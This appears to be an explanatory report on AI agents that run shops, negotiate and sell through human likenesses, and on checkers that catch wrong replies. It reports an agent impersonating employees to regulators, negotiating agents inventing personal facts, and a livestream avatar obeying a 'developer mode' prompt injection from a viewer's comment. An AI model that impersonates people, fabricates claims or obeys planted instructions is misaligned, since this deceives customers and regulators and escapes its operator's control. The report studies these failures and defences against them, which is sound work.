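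Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna, an agent that handles prices, stock, suppliers and customers for a San Francisco shop. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. By September the balance was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and sales did not come close to covering the cost of running the AI. The losses don't prove that Luna prices badly, since a shop also has to pay rent and wages, and the reporter found little there worth buying.

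Forgetting is the failure that has most clearly persisted as the models changed. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Only then did Luna recommend dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. The café's agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that Mona forgets an old order once it drops out of the context window.

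The same weakness could affect the commitments a customer-facing agent makes. If Larkfield's agent promised a customer a discount and had only its own memory to rely on, it might deny the promise a month later. Larkfield can avoid this by storing every offer with the customer's order, where software can fetch it.

Agents have also kept misrepresenting who is speaking. In its first two weeks, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is more serious than Claudius's claim that it would wear a blazer, because the employees were real and the regulators had no reason to doubt the signatures.

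Andon Labs still puts agents in charge of other agents, although this didn't work in Project Vend. Each of its businesses has a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). This keeps Project Vend's division of labour, which did work. Andon Labs reports that its shops improve with each new model, and models stronger than Sonnet 4.6 are already in use, so these trials may make today's agents look worse than they are. However, people still had to approve Luna's decisions in September 2026.

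### Agents on both sides

A human customer in a shop run by an agent can see the price and walk away. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bargained for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person's answers became the instructions for their own agent.

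The agents then met on Slack for a week. A program gave them turns in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They never went back to the people they represented for advice or approval, a setup Anthropic does not recommend for real use. In the market whose results were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

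Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, and participants did not learn until the end which of the four was real. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because the same people offered the same belongings in all four markets, Anthropic could compare what each model got for the same items.

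| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Participant's satisfaction with a deal, out of 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about an eighth of the average price to a buyer or seller. Some gaps were much wider. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several agents bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. The estimates could overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents chose their own trading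 partners and Opus may have found better ones.

Instructions to drive a hard bargain made no significant difference. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that was explained by their higher asking prices. The agents did follow instructions, and one told to act like a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so throughout. So participants with a weak model could not make up for its weakness by telling it to be tough.

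### Why a principal may not notice

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to score individual deals for fairness. A score of 1 meant that a deal was unfair to one side, and a 7 meant that it was unfair to the other side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse deals and did not notice.

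The price difference is well supported, but the evidence that nobody noticed it is weaker. The fairness scale had "fair" in the middle, so in an average, deals that favour one side cancel out deals that favour the other. Participants also ranked the four sets of results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

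Even so, people will probably miss this kind of loss. The ruby's owner, looking at the Haiku deal alone, would see nothing unusual in an asking price of $40 and a sale at $35. Nothing in the conversation would show that another agent could have got $65, and a deal that only a better agent would have found leaves no record. The sums are also small. Participants averaged between five and six deals each, so the weaker model would have cost someone perhaps $12 to $14 in prices, plus the missed deals. Anthropic's survey showed participants the results of all four markets, an advantage that a principal normally lacks.

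A business can make such a comparison itself, though somebody with one bicycle to sell can't. If Larkfield let its agent negotiate, it could randomly assign customers to two models and compare the prices, much as Anthropic did.

An agent can also represent someone poorly by making up facts. Two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply, saying that life had been busy since the move to a new home, and mentioned a chair there that started conversations. The model had invented these details, and Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agents still agreed on a day, and the employee spent it with the dog.

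The invention was harmless here, but an agent selling a bicycle might just as easily invent the claim that its owner had hardly ridden it. The buyer would take this as the seller's word, and the seller might learn of it only when the buyer complained or sued. A principal can be liable for what its agent says. A short interview leaves many gaps for a model to fill. Another participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, apparently because it had judged his tastes correctly but lacked information about what he owned.

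### Whichever offer comes first

In a larger market, an agent also has to decide which sellers to ask. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*, where agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted certain dishes and outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents about menus and facilities, and paid for one of the offers it received.

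The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the things the customer asked for. If the dishes usually cost $20 in total, a restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. A $15 restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores 0 − 15 = −15, because the customer has paid for something that doesn't meet the need.

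When the system handed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. They did less well when they had to search for themselves, and more search results lowered scores further. As the list grew from three results to a hundred, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

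Part of the reason was that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A longer list makes it more likely that the first offer comes from a business that doesn't suit the customer.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait and compare offers. If they are not, Larkfield would gain more customers by speeding up its agent's replies than by cutting the price of its speaker, because a shopper whose agent had accepted the first offer would not find out that Larkfield's was cheaper.

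## What changes when the agent has a real person's face or voice?

An agent with a real person's face or voice represents both the merchant and the person it portrays. Customers may believe a claim because they trust that person, even though that person may never have heard the claim.

Most of the evidence comes from livestream shopping in China, where a presenter shows products in a live video while viewers type questions and buy through the same app. Huld's *Selling Through Livestreams in China?* reports livestream sales of more than 5 trillion yuan (about $736 billion) for 2025, nearly a third of the country's online retail. A human presenter tires after a few hours, so merchants have a strong reason to want a copy of the presenter that can keep selling overnight.

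### How a company makes and runs a likeness

An AI copy of a person is made from recordings of them. A basic livestream copy takes one camera and five minutes of footage, according to New Lines Magazine, but a convincing copy of somebody famous may take much more. The technology company Baidu built an avatar of Luo Yonghao, a smartphone company founder who later sold goods by livestream. Its model learned to mimic his jokes and style from five years of videos, according to a CNBC report quoted in ArnoldIT's *China Smart, US Dumb* (2025).

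A voice model learns a person's accent, pace and intonation, and can then read any text in that voice. *JD.com Debuts AI Digital Representative of Founder Richard Liu During Livestream* (2024) describes this work at the online retailer. The engineers first used mostly Liu's formal speeches, but these were too ceremonious for a shopping stream, so they chose his recent casual conversations instead.

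A video model produces the face and matches the mouth and gestures to the generated speech, but the match sometimes fails. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* (2025) describes an AI copy of one of Brother's human sales representatives that presents the company's printers at all hours on the shopping site Taobao. Every few minutes, the copy's body freezes while its lips keep moving.

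A language model can draft the avatar's product script from the merchant's facts, and staff can edit it before the stream. With newer avatars, software passes viewers' comments during the stream to a language model, which writes answers for the voice model to speak. Older avatars gave pre-written answers, which somebody could approve in advance.

Suppose Larkfield makes a likeness of Maya, one of its saleswomen, to sell speakers by livestream overnight. Maya and Larkfield can review only some parts of it beforehand.

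| Part | When the software produces it | What Larkfield and Maya can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice | Samples before the stream, the rest during it | Whether the samples look and sound like Maya |
| Product script | Before the stream | Every sentence |
| Prices and stock | During the stream | Where the figures will come from |
| Answers to viewers | During the stream | The model's instructions and source documents, but not the answers |

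A script may still change after staff have approved it. JD's control software tracks stock during a stream, skips sold-out products, and adapts the script to what is in demand.

Luo's avatar drew on 97,000 Chinese characters of AI-written product descriptions, according to *“数字人”来了,主播们将何去何从?* (Qin, 2025), an article on what digital presenters mean for human ones. The stream lasted a little over six hours, so the text could have filled nearly all of it at roughly 270 characters a minute, close to an ordinary speaking pace in Mandarin. Staff could have read all the text first if the model wrote it before the stream, but not if the model wrote it during the stream.

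Live comments also let strangers give the avatar instructions. In mid-2025, an avatar selling spa packages read out a comment telling it that it was in developer mode and should meow 100 times. It meowed for 46 seconds and then went back to its script. Engineers call this prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. In Larkfield's chat window, only the person who tried the trick would see the result, but if Maya were on a livestream, every viewer would see it.

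A merchant can avoid generated answers by having a person control the avatar live, using motion capture and a converted voice. That person chooses the words, but viewers may see someone else's face. Huang (2026), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a law firm's guide for retailers, distinguishes these avatars from those that software controls.

### What the likenesses have sold

| Likeness | Stream | Sales the companies reported |
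|---|---|---|
| Richard Liu, JD's founder | April 2024, over 20 million views in the first hour | 50 million yuan |
| Luo Yonghao | June 2025, over 13 million views in more than six hours | 55 million yuan (about $7.7 million) |
| Brother's sales representative | Around the clock on Taobao | $2,500 in the first two hours, and livestream sales up 30% since the switch to avatars |

These figures come from companies that sell or use the technology. Luo's figure is gross merchandise value, which usually includes orders that customers later cancel or return.

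TechNode (2025) reports that Luo's avatar sold more in several categories, including electronics and food, than Luo had in his first stream on the same platform a month earlier. But the avatar streamed for more than six hours, while Luo had streamed for just over four. The avatar was also a novelty, as the first AI copy of a top Chinese influencer to host an entire stream. The comparison shows that a likeness can draw a large audience once, but it is weak evidence of how one would do in a typical stream.

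Brother's likeness is closer to everyday use. The marketing company PLTFRM built it and sometimes runs mixed streams, in which the human representative works for a few hours and the avatar takes over while she rests. Alexandre Ouairy, a founder of PLTFRM, told 404 Media that a real person sells better for the first few minutes or the first hour, but that sales then fall as she tires, which the avatar doesn't do.

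The 30% rise in Brother's sales may also come from longer hours. If the representative used to stream for four hours a day, for example, and the avatar streams for 24, average sales per hour would have fallen to about a fifth of what they were. The longer hours could still be profitable, since an extra hour costs very little.

Independent researchers found weaker results. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues followed 328 products of a fashion retailer on Tmall, another large shopping site. Digital presenters promoted 72 of the products, human presenters promoted 74, and 182 had no presenter. Sales rose significantly with human presenters, but sales with digital presenters were not significantly better than with no presenter. The researchers did not assign the presenters at random, so differences between the products could explain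 part of these results.

A randomised experiment with an online grocer started with a cartoon-like avatar and added one improvement after another. Better live answers to viewers' questions raised the number of items sold by 25% and revenue by 86%, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025). A more human voice and appearance helped less. Only the avatars with better answers sold as much as human presenters did.

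Merchants therefore have a commercial reason to let the model improvise more, but neither they nor the person portrayed can review improvised answers beforehand.

### The merchant and the person portrayed

Larkfield wants Maya's likeness to sell speakers. Maya may want that too, but she also wants customers and future employers to think she is honest. If the likeness exaggerates, Larkfield gets the sale, but customers may blame Maya for years.

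In the Chinese cases, the interests of the seller and the person the avatar copies overlap to different degrees. Liu founded JD, whose goods his avatar sold, so he had little to gain from a sale that damaged the company. Luo lent his reputation to other companies' products. Brother's representative probably has the least power to refuse, and the avatar that covers for her while she rests could eventually take her other hours too.

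People in the trade think that viewers buy because they trust the presenter. Lu Lin, a host at a Shanghai agency, told Reuters that an AI might just tell a shopper to take a medium or a large, while a human host would give a more nuanced answer and build trust (*China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping*, 2026). The analyst Mo Daiqing also doubts that virtual presenters can fully form emotional connections with fans (Fan, *Digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce*, 2025). Both may be right, though Lu Lin, as a human host, has an interest in saying so.

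Researchers do not yet know how much an avatar's sales depend on whose face it has. Liu and colleagues varied how human their avatars looked and sounded, but not whom they resembled. A merchant could test this by randomly assigning viewers to watch either a familiar face or an invented one deliver the same script. If the familiar face sold more, the difference would measure how much viewers' trust in that person carried over to words written by software.

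That trust can also turn into resentment. Reuters reports a backlash against some influencers who revealed that AI avatars were appearing in their place.

### "I tested this myself"

中国妇女网's *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026), an article about AI doctors that sell medicine, reports that many online presenters who claim to have tested a product are AI creations. An invented character has no body to test a product with, so the claim is false even if the product is good.

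A regulator in Guangzhou punished such a claim on 13 November 2026. Fang Taozi, the heroine of an AI-generated drama series, does not portray a real person. In August, the company behind her published a video on her account in which she advertised coloured contact lenses, saying that she had worn them all day and that they were comfortable. The market regulator of Panyu district found that the company had made up the effects of using the product, ordered it to stop the advertising and fined it 68,288 yuan (about $10,000).

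The fine was small compared with what the character could earn. Song (2026) reports in *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* that her account's list price was 168,000 yuan for a video of up to 20 seconds. If the lens company paid close to that, the fine was less than half the fee.

Lawyers whom Song interviewed agreed that AI characters may advertise but stressed different problems with this video. Li Yunkai, a partner at a Beijing law firm, thinks that an AI character's first-person claims about using a product are likely to mislead consumers, because the character cannot use it. He also pointed out that the video continued the drama's plot, so viewers might not have recognised it as an advertisement. Zhu Wei, a law professor, approved of the penalty because coloured lenses count as medical devices in China. Their advertisements therefore need official approval, and a company can't avoid that requirement by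 using a digital presenter.

When the agent uses a real person's likeness, the same claim can be true, because that person may have tested the product. Suppose Maya has used Larkfield's speaker at home for a month and writes a line about it for the script. Her likeness then repeats her own testimony. A minute later, a viewer asks whether the speaker is waterproof, and the model answers, "I use mine in the shower." Maya has never done so, but the viewer hears both statements in the same voice.

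The model could easily produce such a line, since real presenters talk like that. A trading agent in Anthropic's market similarly made a false claim that it had recently moved house. Larkfield can lower the risk by limiting first-person claims to a list Maya has approved. For everything else, the likeness would cite the product's documents, as in "The manufacturer says it resists splashes but shouldn't go under water."

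Testimony also goes out of date. Li Jiaqi, a presenter with more than 100 million followers, told Reuters that AI is "always yesterday's version of me". He was talking about new ideas, but the remark also applies to opinions. If Maya's speaker breaks in its second month, her likeness will keep praising it until somebody changes the script.

### What has the person agreed to?

The Shanghai lawyer Yu Zhinong says in Sixth Tone's *How AI Hosts Flooded China’s Livestream Platforms* that anyone who commissions a digital avatar for commercial use should first get consent from the person whose likeness it uses. Copies made without consent, such as the fake of the actress Wu Yue that sold cosmetics, are impersonations and do not represent any principal.

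Agreeing to have a likeness made does not settle what the likeness may say. When Maya agrees, she can watch a sample and read the script, but she can't read the answers her likeness will give because viewers haven't asked their questions yet. With an ordinary advertisement, the advertiser can show her the finished film.

An agreement can still set limits. Maya's could list the products her likeness may sell, require her approval for any statement about her own life or opinions, and give her access to recordings of the streams. It should also let her stop the use of her likeness at short notice and specify what happens to it when she leaves Larkfield. She might reasonably ask for a share of the overnight sales too. But because she is negotiating with her employer, she may accept less than Luo would.

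Responsibility for false claims makes the terms more important. In Zhu's view, an authorised digital double of a real person is legally much the same as an ordinary endorsement, so the person can be held responsible. That seems fair for a celebrity who approved the script and took a fee, but harsh on somebody whose avatar generated a false answer without her knowledge. Ying Jie, another Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the avatar's operator is liable for false advertising, just as it would be if it had used human presenters. Both views can be right, since the law may hold more than one party responsible for the same advertisement.

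### China's rules for digital presenters

In May 2023, Douyin, China's version of TikTok, introduced rules requiring creators to label AI-generated content, avatar owners to register under their real names, and a human to supervise any AI livestream. Reuters reports that Douyin has since banned fully AI-generated livestreams and still requires presenters to disclose digital hosts in other streams. In early December 2026, its local-services arm also barred creators from using AI to invent experiences, such as a queue outside a restaurant, according to the Securities Times' *抖音生活服务新规* (2026).

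China's national rules for livestream shopping took effect on 1 February 2026. They allow AI presenters but require a label throughout the stream. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as the first such rules to cover virtual presenters. According to Huld, they also prohibit using AI to impersonate others for commercial promotion, and they make the operator of the livestream liable for unlawful use of an AI presenter. The operator must monitor the stream in real time, correct mistakes immediately, and keep records of incidents for at least three years.

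The rules treat influential people who recommend another seller's product in their own name or image as advertisers' spokespeople, with their own duties under the Advertising Law. This would probably cover Luo if he authorised an avatar, because viewers see his image recommending other companies' goods. It probably would not cover Brother's own representative if she had an avatar, because she speaks for the seller.

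A label helps only if viewers can see it. In 2025, before these rules took effect, Brother's stream carried the label "AI streamer", but the app's comment features covered almost all of it. In November 2026, Song tried a popular video generator and found it would export a clip without its AI label for an extra fee.

Live monitoring also reduces the savings that make avatars attractive. JD said in 2024 that its avatars answered 70% of routine live questions without a person, and that a business could run thousands of streams at once. It now says the avatars cut operating costs by 80% to 90%, and it has offered the service free to merchants since December 2025. Yanwen Wang, one of Liu's co-authors, suggests having one person watch several AI streams and step in to answer questions. The cost depends on how many streams one person can follow closely enough to notice a false answer, and Wang gives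 no number.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a further set of rules on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, but they are still a draft. Tang (2026) reports in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the draft covers virtual figures that simulate human appearance, whether software or a live person drives them. Chen (2026), a law professor, says in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that the draft forbids building a digital human from somebody's face or voice without their consent. The draft also makes the businesses that supply and use the digital human share the duty to review content, and assigns final responsibility to whoever actually controls the digital human.

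That principle would help Maya, because Larkfield runs her likeness and writes its instructions. Larkfield would be responsible for the claim about the shower. A celebrity whose own company operates the avatar would find it harder to blame someone else.

The draft would also require security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the authorities, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. Xiangxiang Ma's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) argues that the obligations should depend more on risk and be lighter for small firms. In the summer, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, listed the regulator as still processing comments on the draft. In August, Chen urged the regulator to adopt the rules soon, but it does not appear to have issued a final text by early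 December.

### Consent and labels outside China

Western companies make likenesses too, but mostly for other purposes. Fortune (2025) reports that about 150,000 users of Synthesia, a British company, made avatars of themselves in the year to June 2025, and that the most common uses of its avatars were staff training and internal messages. An avatar that reads a fixed training script raises fewer problems than one that answers customers, because someone can check the whole video first. American and European companies have asked PLTFRM about livestream sellers like Brother's. By August 2025, PLTFRM had tested English-speaking avatars but had not put any into use.

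In the United States, most rules on consent come from state law. New York requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name, picture or voice in advertising. California has more detailed rules for contracts that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Since 2025, such a contract term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. "Answering customers' questions" might not be specific enough. But Larkfield could argue that Maya would never have worked overnight, so her likeness isn't replacing any work she would have done.

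Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from creating testimonials, such as "I tested this myself", that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. The rule would allow Maya's own sentence about her month with the speaker, but the sentence about the shower would be hard to defend.

A New York law in force since June 2026 requires advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, which it defines as performers whom viewers cannot recognise as any real, identifiable performer. It would apply to Fang Taozi but probably not to a recognisable copy of Maya. The EU's AI Act would cover a realistic copy of Maya, even though she agreed to it. The Act requires businesses to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, among other things, and would falsely appear authentic.

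## How can a wrong statement be stopped before it reaches the customer?

A business can stop a wrong statement after the model drafts a reply and before the customer reads it. Software can supply the facts, check the draft, or block the action that the draft announces. These defences catch different errors, and the checks that rely on a language model also hold back some correct replies.

Suppose a customer named Ben writes to Larkfield about $60 headphones that arrived twelve days ago. "I've been wearing them all week and I don't like the sound. Can I send them back?" Larkfield's agent drafts this answer:

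"Yes, you're well within our 30 days. Send them back and we'll refund $60 to your card when they arrive."

Larkfield doesn't refund opened headphones, so Ben isn't owed the refund promised in the draft. If he reads the draft and sends the headphones back, he will have a decent argument that Larkfield has to pay.

### Taking prices and terms from a database

A model can't misquote a rule if ordinary software supplies the wording. Larkfield could have the model put a placeholder for the item's return terms in its draft. The software would then read the product type from Ben's order and replace the placeholder with the stored sentence "We refund headphones within 30 days of delivery if you haven't opened them." That sentence contains both the rule and its exception, so the model can't quote one and leave out the other.

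*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the company T-Tech that answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses. When a referral seems to be missing, a tool searches the bank's records and returns a finished reply with the outcome and the deadlines. The agent has to quote this reply word for word.

The model still writes the words around the placeholder. Ben might receive "Yes, send them back! We refund headphones within 30 days of delivery if you haven't opened them", and he could easily act on the first sentence. Larkfield could add a filter that stops any price, percentage or number of days that did not come from the database. It would have caught the 80% discount that the British shop's chatbot made up, but it would miss "Yes, you'll get your money back", which contains no figure.

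A prewritten answer can also be the wrong one for the question. T-Tech's previous bot sorted requests by fixed rules and often answered with prewritten text. Professional reviewers found at least one error in 25.9% of its conversations, compared with 9.3% for the language-model agent that replaced it. Stoianov and colleagues don't say how many of the old bot's errors came from choosing the wrong answer.

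### Checking each claim against a source

A grounding check splits a reply into claims and tests whether the principal's documents or records support each one. A language model usually does both steps. Ben's draft contains at least four claims.

| Claim in the draft | What the sources contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield has a 30-day refund period | The general rule in the policy document | Supported |
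| Ben is within it | The order record, with delivery twelve days ago | Supported |
| He paid $60 | The order record | Supported |
| Larkfield will refund these headphones | The exception for opened headphones, and Ben's remark that he has worn them | Contradicted |

Only the last claim is wrong, and it is the hardest to check. The checker has to find the exception and work out from "wearing them all week" that Ben has opened the box. If the agent's search missed the exception and the checker sees only what that search retrieved, the checker will miss it too. The checker therefore needs its own search or the whole policy document.

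A checker's instructions also affect which errors it catches. The grounding prompt in *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and documents, counts a claim as grounded if it follows easily from one part of a document, even if another part contradicts it. Under that prompt, the statement about Ben's refund could pass because the 30-day rule supports it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test cases for LLM judges, has its checker skip negative claims unless the source directly contradicts them. That checker would skip the invented policy "We don't refund sale items" because Larkfield's document doesn't mention sale items.

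The prompt in *Mind the Gap* (2026) suits customer service better. It labels each claim in a support reply correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and a claim that the reference answer doesn't address can't be labelled correct. If Cursor had sent only claims labelled correct, its false one-device rule would not have reached customers.

The best recent measurement of a grounding check comes from T-Tech, where Stoianov and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5.2 and ran it on past replies by human staff. It compared each claim with the documents and customer records that the AI agent could use. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the claims that lacked full support. The team had tuned it to miss as few of these as possible, and 34% of the claims it flagged were false alarms.

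On a larger set of 2,760 replies by T-Tech's own staff, the checker found full support for 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims. Blocking every reply with a flagged item would have held back 45% of the replies. Yet a manual review suggested that staff errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. The staff often knew things that the agent's sources did not contain, such as the status of a customer's application. A strict grounding check is therefore practical only for a business whose documents and records are nearly complete.

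Asking the agent to check its own draft is cheaper but prevents few wrong statements. GPT-5.5 wrote a reply, looked for unsupported claims and broken rules, and then revised it. A separate judge flagged 15.8% of the revised answers, compared with 17.5% without the self-check, but the share that met the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. T-Tech trained a smaller model with rewards for supported claims, which reduced the flagged share to 8.6%.

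Those percentages depend heavily on which model does the flagging. When four models checked the same answers from T-Tech's trained agent, GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% of them, GPT-5.5 8.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7% and Kimi K3 1.5%. All four flagged fewer errors for this agent than for an earlier version. Larkfield could use such a checker to compare two versions of its agent, but not to find out how often either is wrong.

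### A judge that reads the whole conversation

An LLM judge can read the entire conversation alongside the policy document, so it can notice errors other than false claims, such as a refund made without the customer's confirmation. In Ben's case, it would read his remark about wearing the headphones.

Yang and colleagues tested how well LLM judges can identify which rule governs each of an agent's turns and whether the agent broke it. They planted violations in 318 simulated conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance by replacing some of the agent's instructions with incompatible ones, so that the agent broke the real rules at known points. The conversations averaged about 17 turns and 3.7 violations. The researchers also searched for replacements that led to violations another LLM judge missed, so these violations are probably harder to detect than everyday errors.

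| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations judged correctly at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15–27% | 0–3% |
| Small model trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three industries. The last judge has only 8 billion parameters, but after training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations it beat GPT-5 on both measures in every industry. A business with good examples of its own agent's errors may therefore not need the largest model as a judge.

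The team also reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand. On turns with a violation, 70% of its errors came from matching the turn to the wrong rule. It might make the same mistake with Ben's draft by checking it against the general return rule, which the draft satisfies, instead of the exception for headphones. GPT-5 also accepted behaviour that only resembled what the rule required, such as continuing the conversation when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person. On turns without a violation, it sometimes faulted the agent for not using exact wording that no rule required.

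*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found much weaker results. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them. He compared four automatic ways of scoring the conversations: the benchmark's own scoring, an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy document, and a simple rule that checked only whether the agent had changed a record when it should not have, or had not changed one when it should have.

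The four methods' judgments of whether the agent had complied with the policy matched the human labels in 59.5% to 67.2% of conversations, after weighting to represent the full set. Judging every conversation compliant would have matched the labels in 68.8%.

Part of the explanation is that people find this question hard too. The two annotators agreed on only 74% of conversations, even after meeting to settle their criteria. Im's main judge was also a small, old model, GPT-4.1 mini. But it also did poorly on clear errors. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket. The judge approved all 11, whether or not it had the policy document. The simple rule caught all of them without a language model, but it needs somebody to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

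GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it didn't have the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. If Larkfield used this judge with the document to block replies, the judge would interrupt most of the correct conversations.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Yang and colleagues knew where the violations were because they had planted them, and they asked about one turn at a time, while Im's judges gave a single verdict on a whole conversation. Asking narrow questions probably helps. But a judge that detects most violations can also raise many false alarms, so a business has to measure both on its own conversations before it lets a judge block anything.

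### What a checker costs in good replies

False alarms matter so much because most replies are right. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 replies and 1% of them are wrong. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of the wrong replies and holds 5% of the right ones.

- Of the 1,000 wrong replies, it stops 800 and lets 200 through.
- Of the 99,000 good replies, it holds 4,950.

It holds 5,750 replies in all, and only 800 of those, about 14%, are actually wrong. In general, if b is the share of replies that are wrong, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of good replies that it holds:

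share of held replies that are wrong = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

| Change to the example | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Good replies held | Held replies that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Checker catches 95% of errors | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Checker holds only 1% of good replies | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |
| Checker reads only the 10,000 replies that contain a commitment | 720 | 280 | 455 | 61% |

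The last row assumes that 900 of the 1,000 errors are in replies that contain a commitment. Checking only those replies lets 80 more errors through but holds almost 4,500 fewer good replies. Larkfield would probably prefer that, since an error about a parcel's location usually costs less than a refund promised by mistake.

Two-thirds of the flags from T-Tech's checker were correct, partly because unsupported claims were common in the replies it checked. If the 100 test examples were typical, it wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the supported claims. In a shop where 1% of claims lacked support, only 8% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

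A checker is more likely to hold a long reply by mistake because the reply contains more claims. T-Tech's staff made about three factual claims per reply. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, it will hold about 14% of correct replies with three claims.

### Compiling a written policy into gates

A policy gate can block a forbidden action without a judge, but somebody has to write its conditions, and a long policy may need dozens.

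Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate most of this work. Their system turns a written policy into gates in four steps:

1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into a candidate rule, which combines a condition with the tools that it should restrict. The model has to choose from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which candidates go forward.
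3. Software tests whether each candidate can work, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

Only the second step uses a language model, and it takes place before the agent talks to any customer. During a conversation, the gate checks each tool call against facts from earlier tool results and the customer's own messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so if the agent writes "the customer has confirmed" when the customer has not, the gate still blocks the call.

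The third step is essential because language models produce rules that look sensible but can't work. In the retail test, the policy told agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no agent could have done anything. Another proposed rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. The software corrected both rules by comparing each with a list of the tools and what they do.

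These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail. After the software merged duplicates, 79 airline candidates became 10 rules and 53 retail candidates became 5. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

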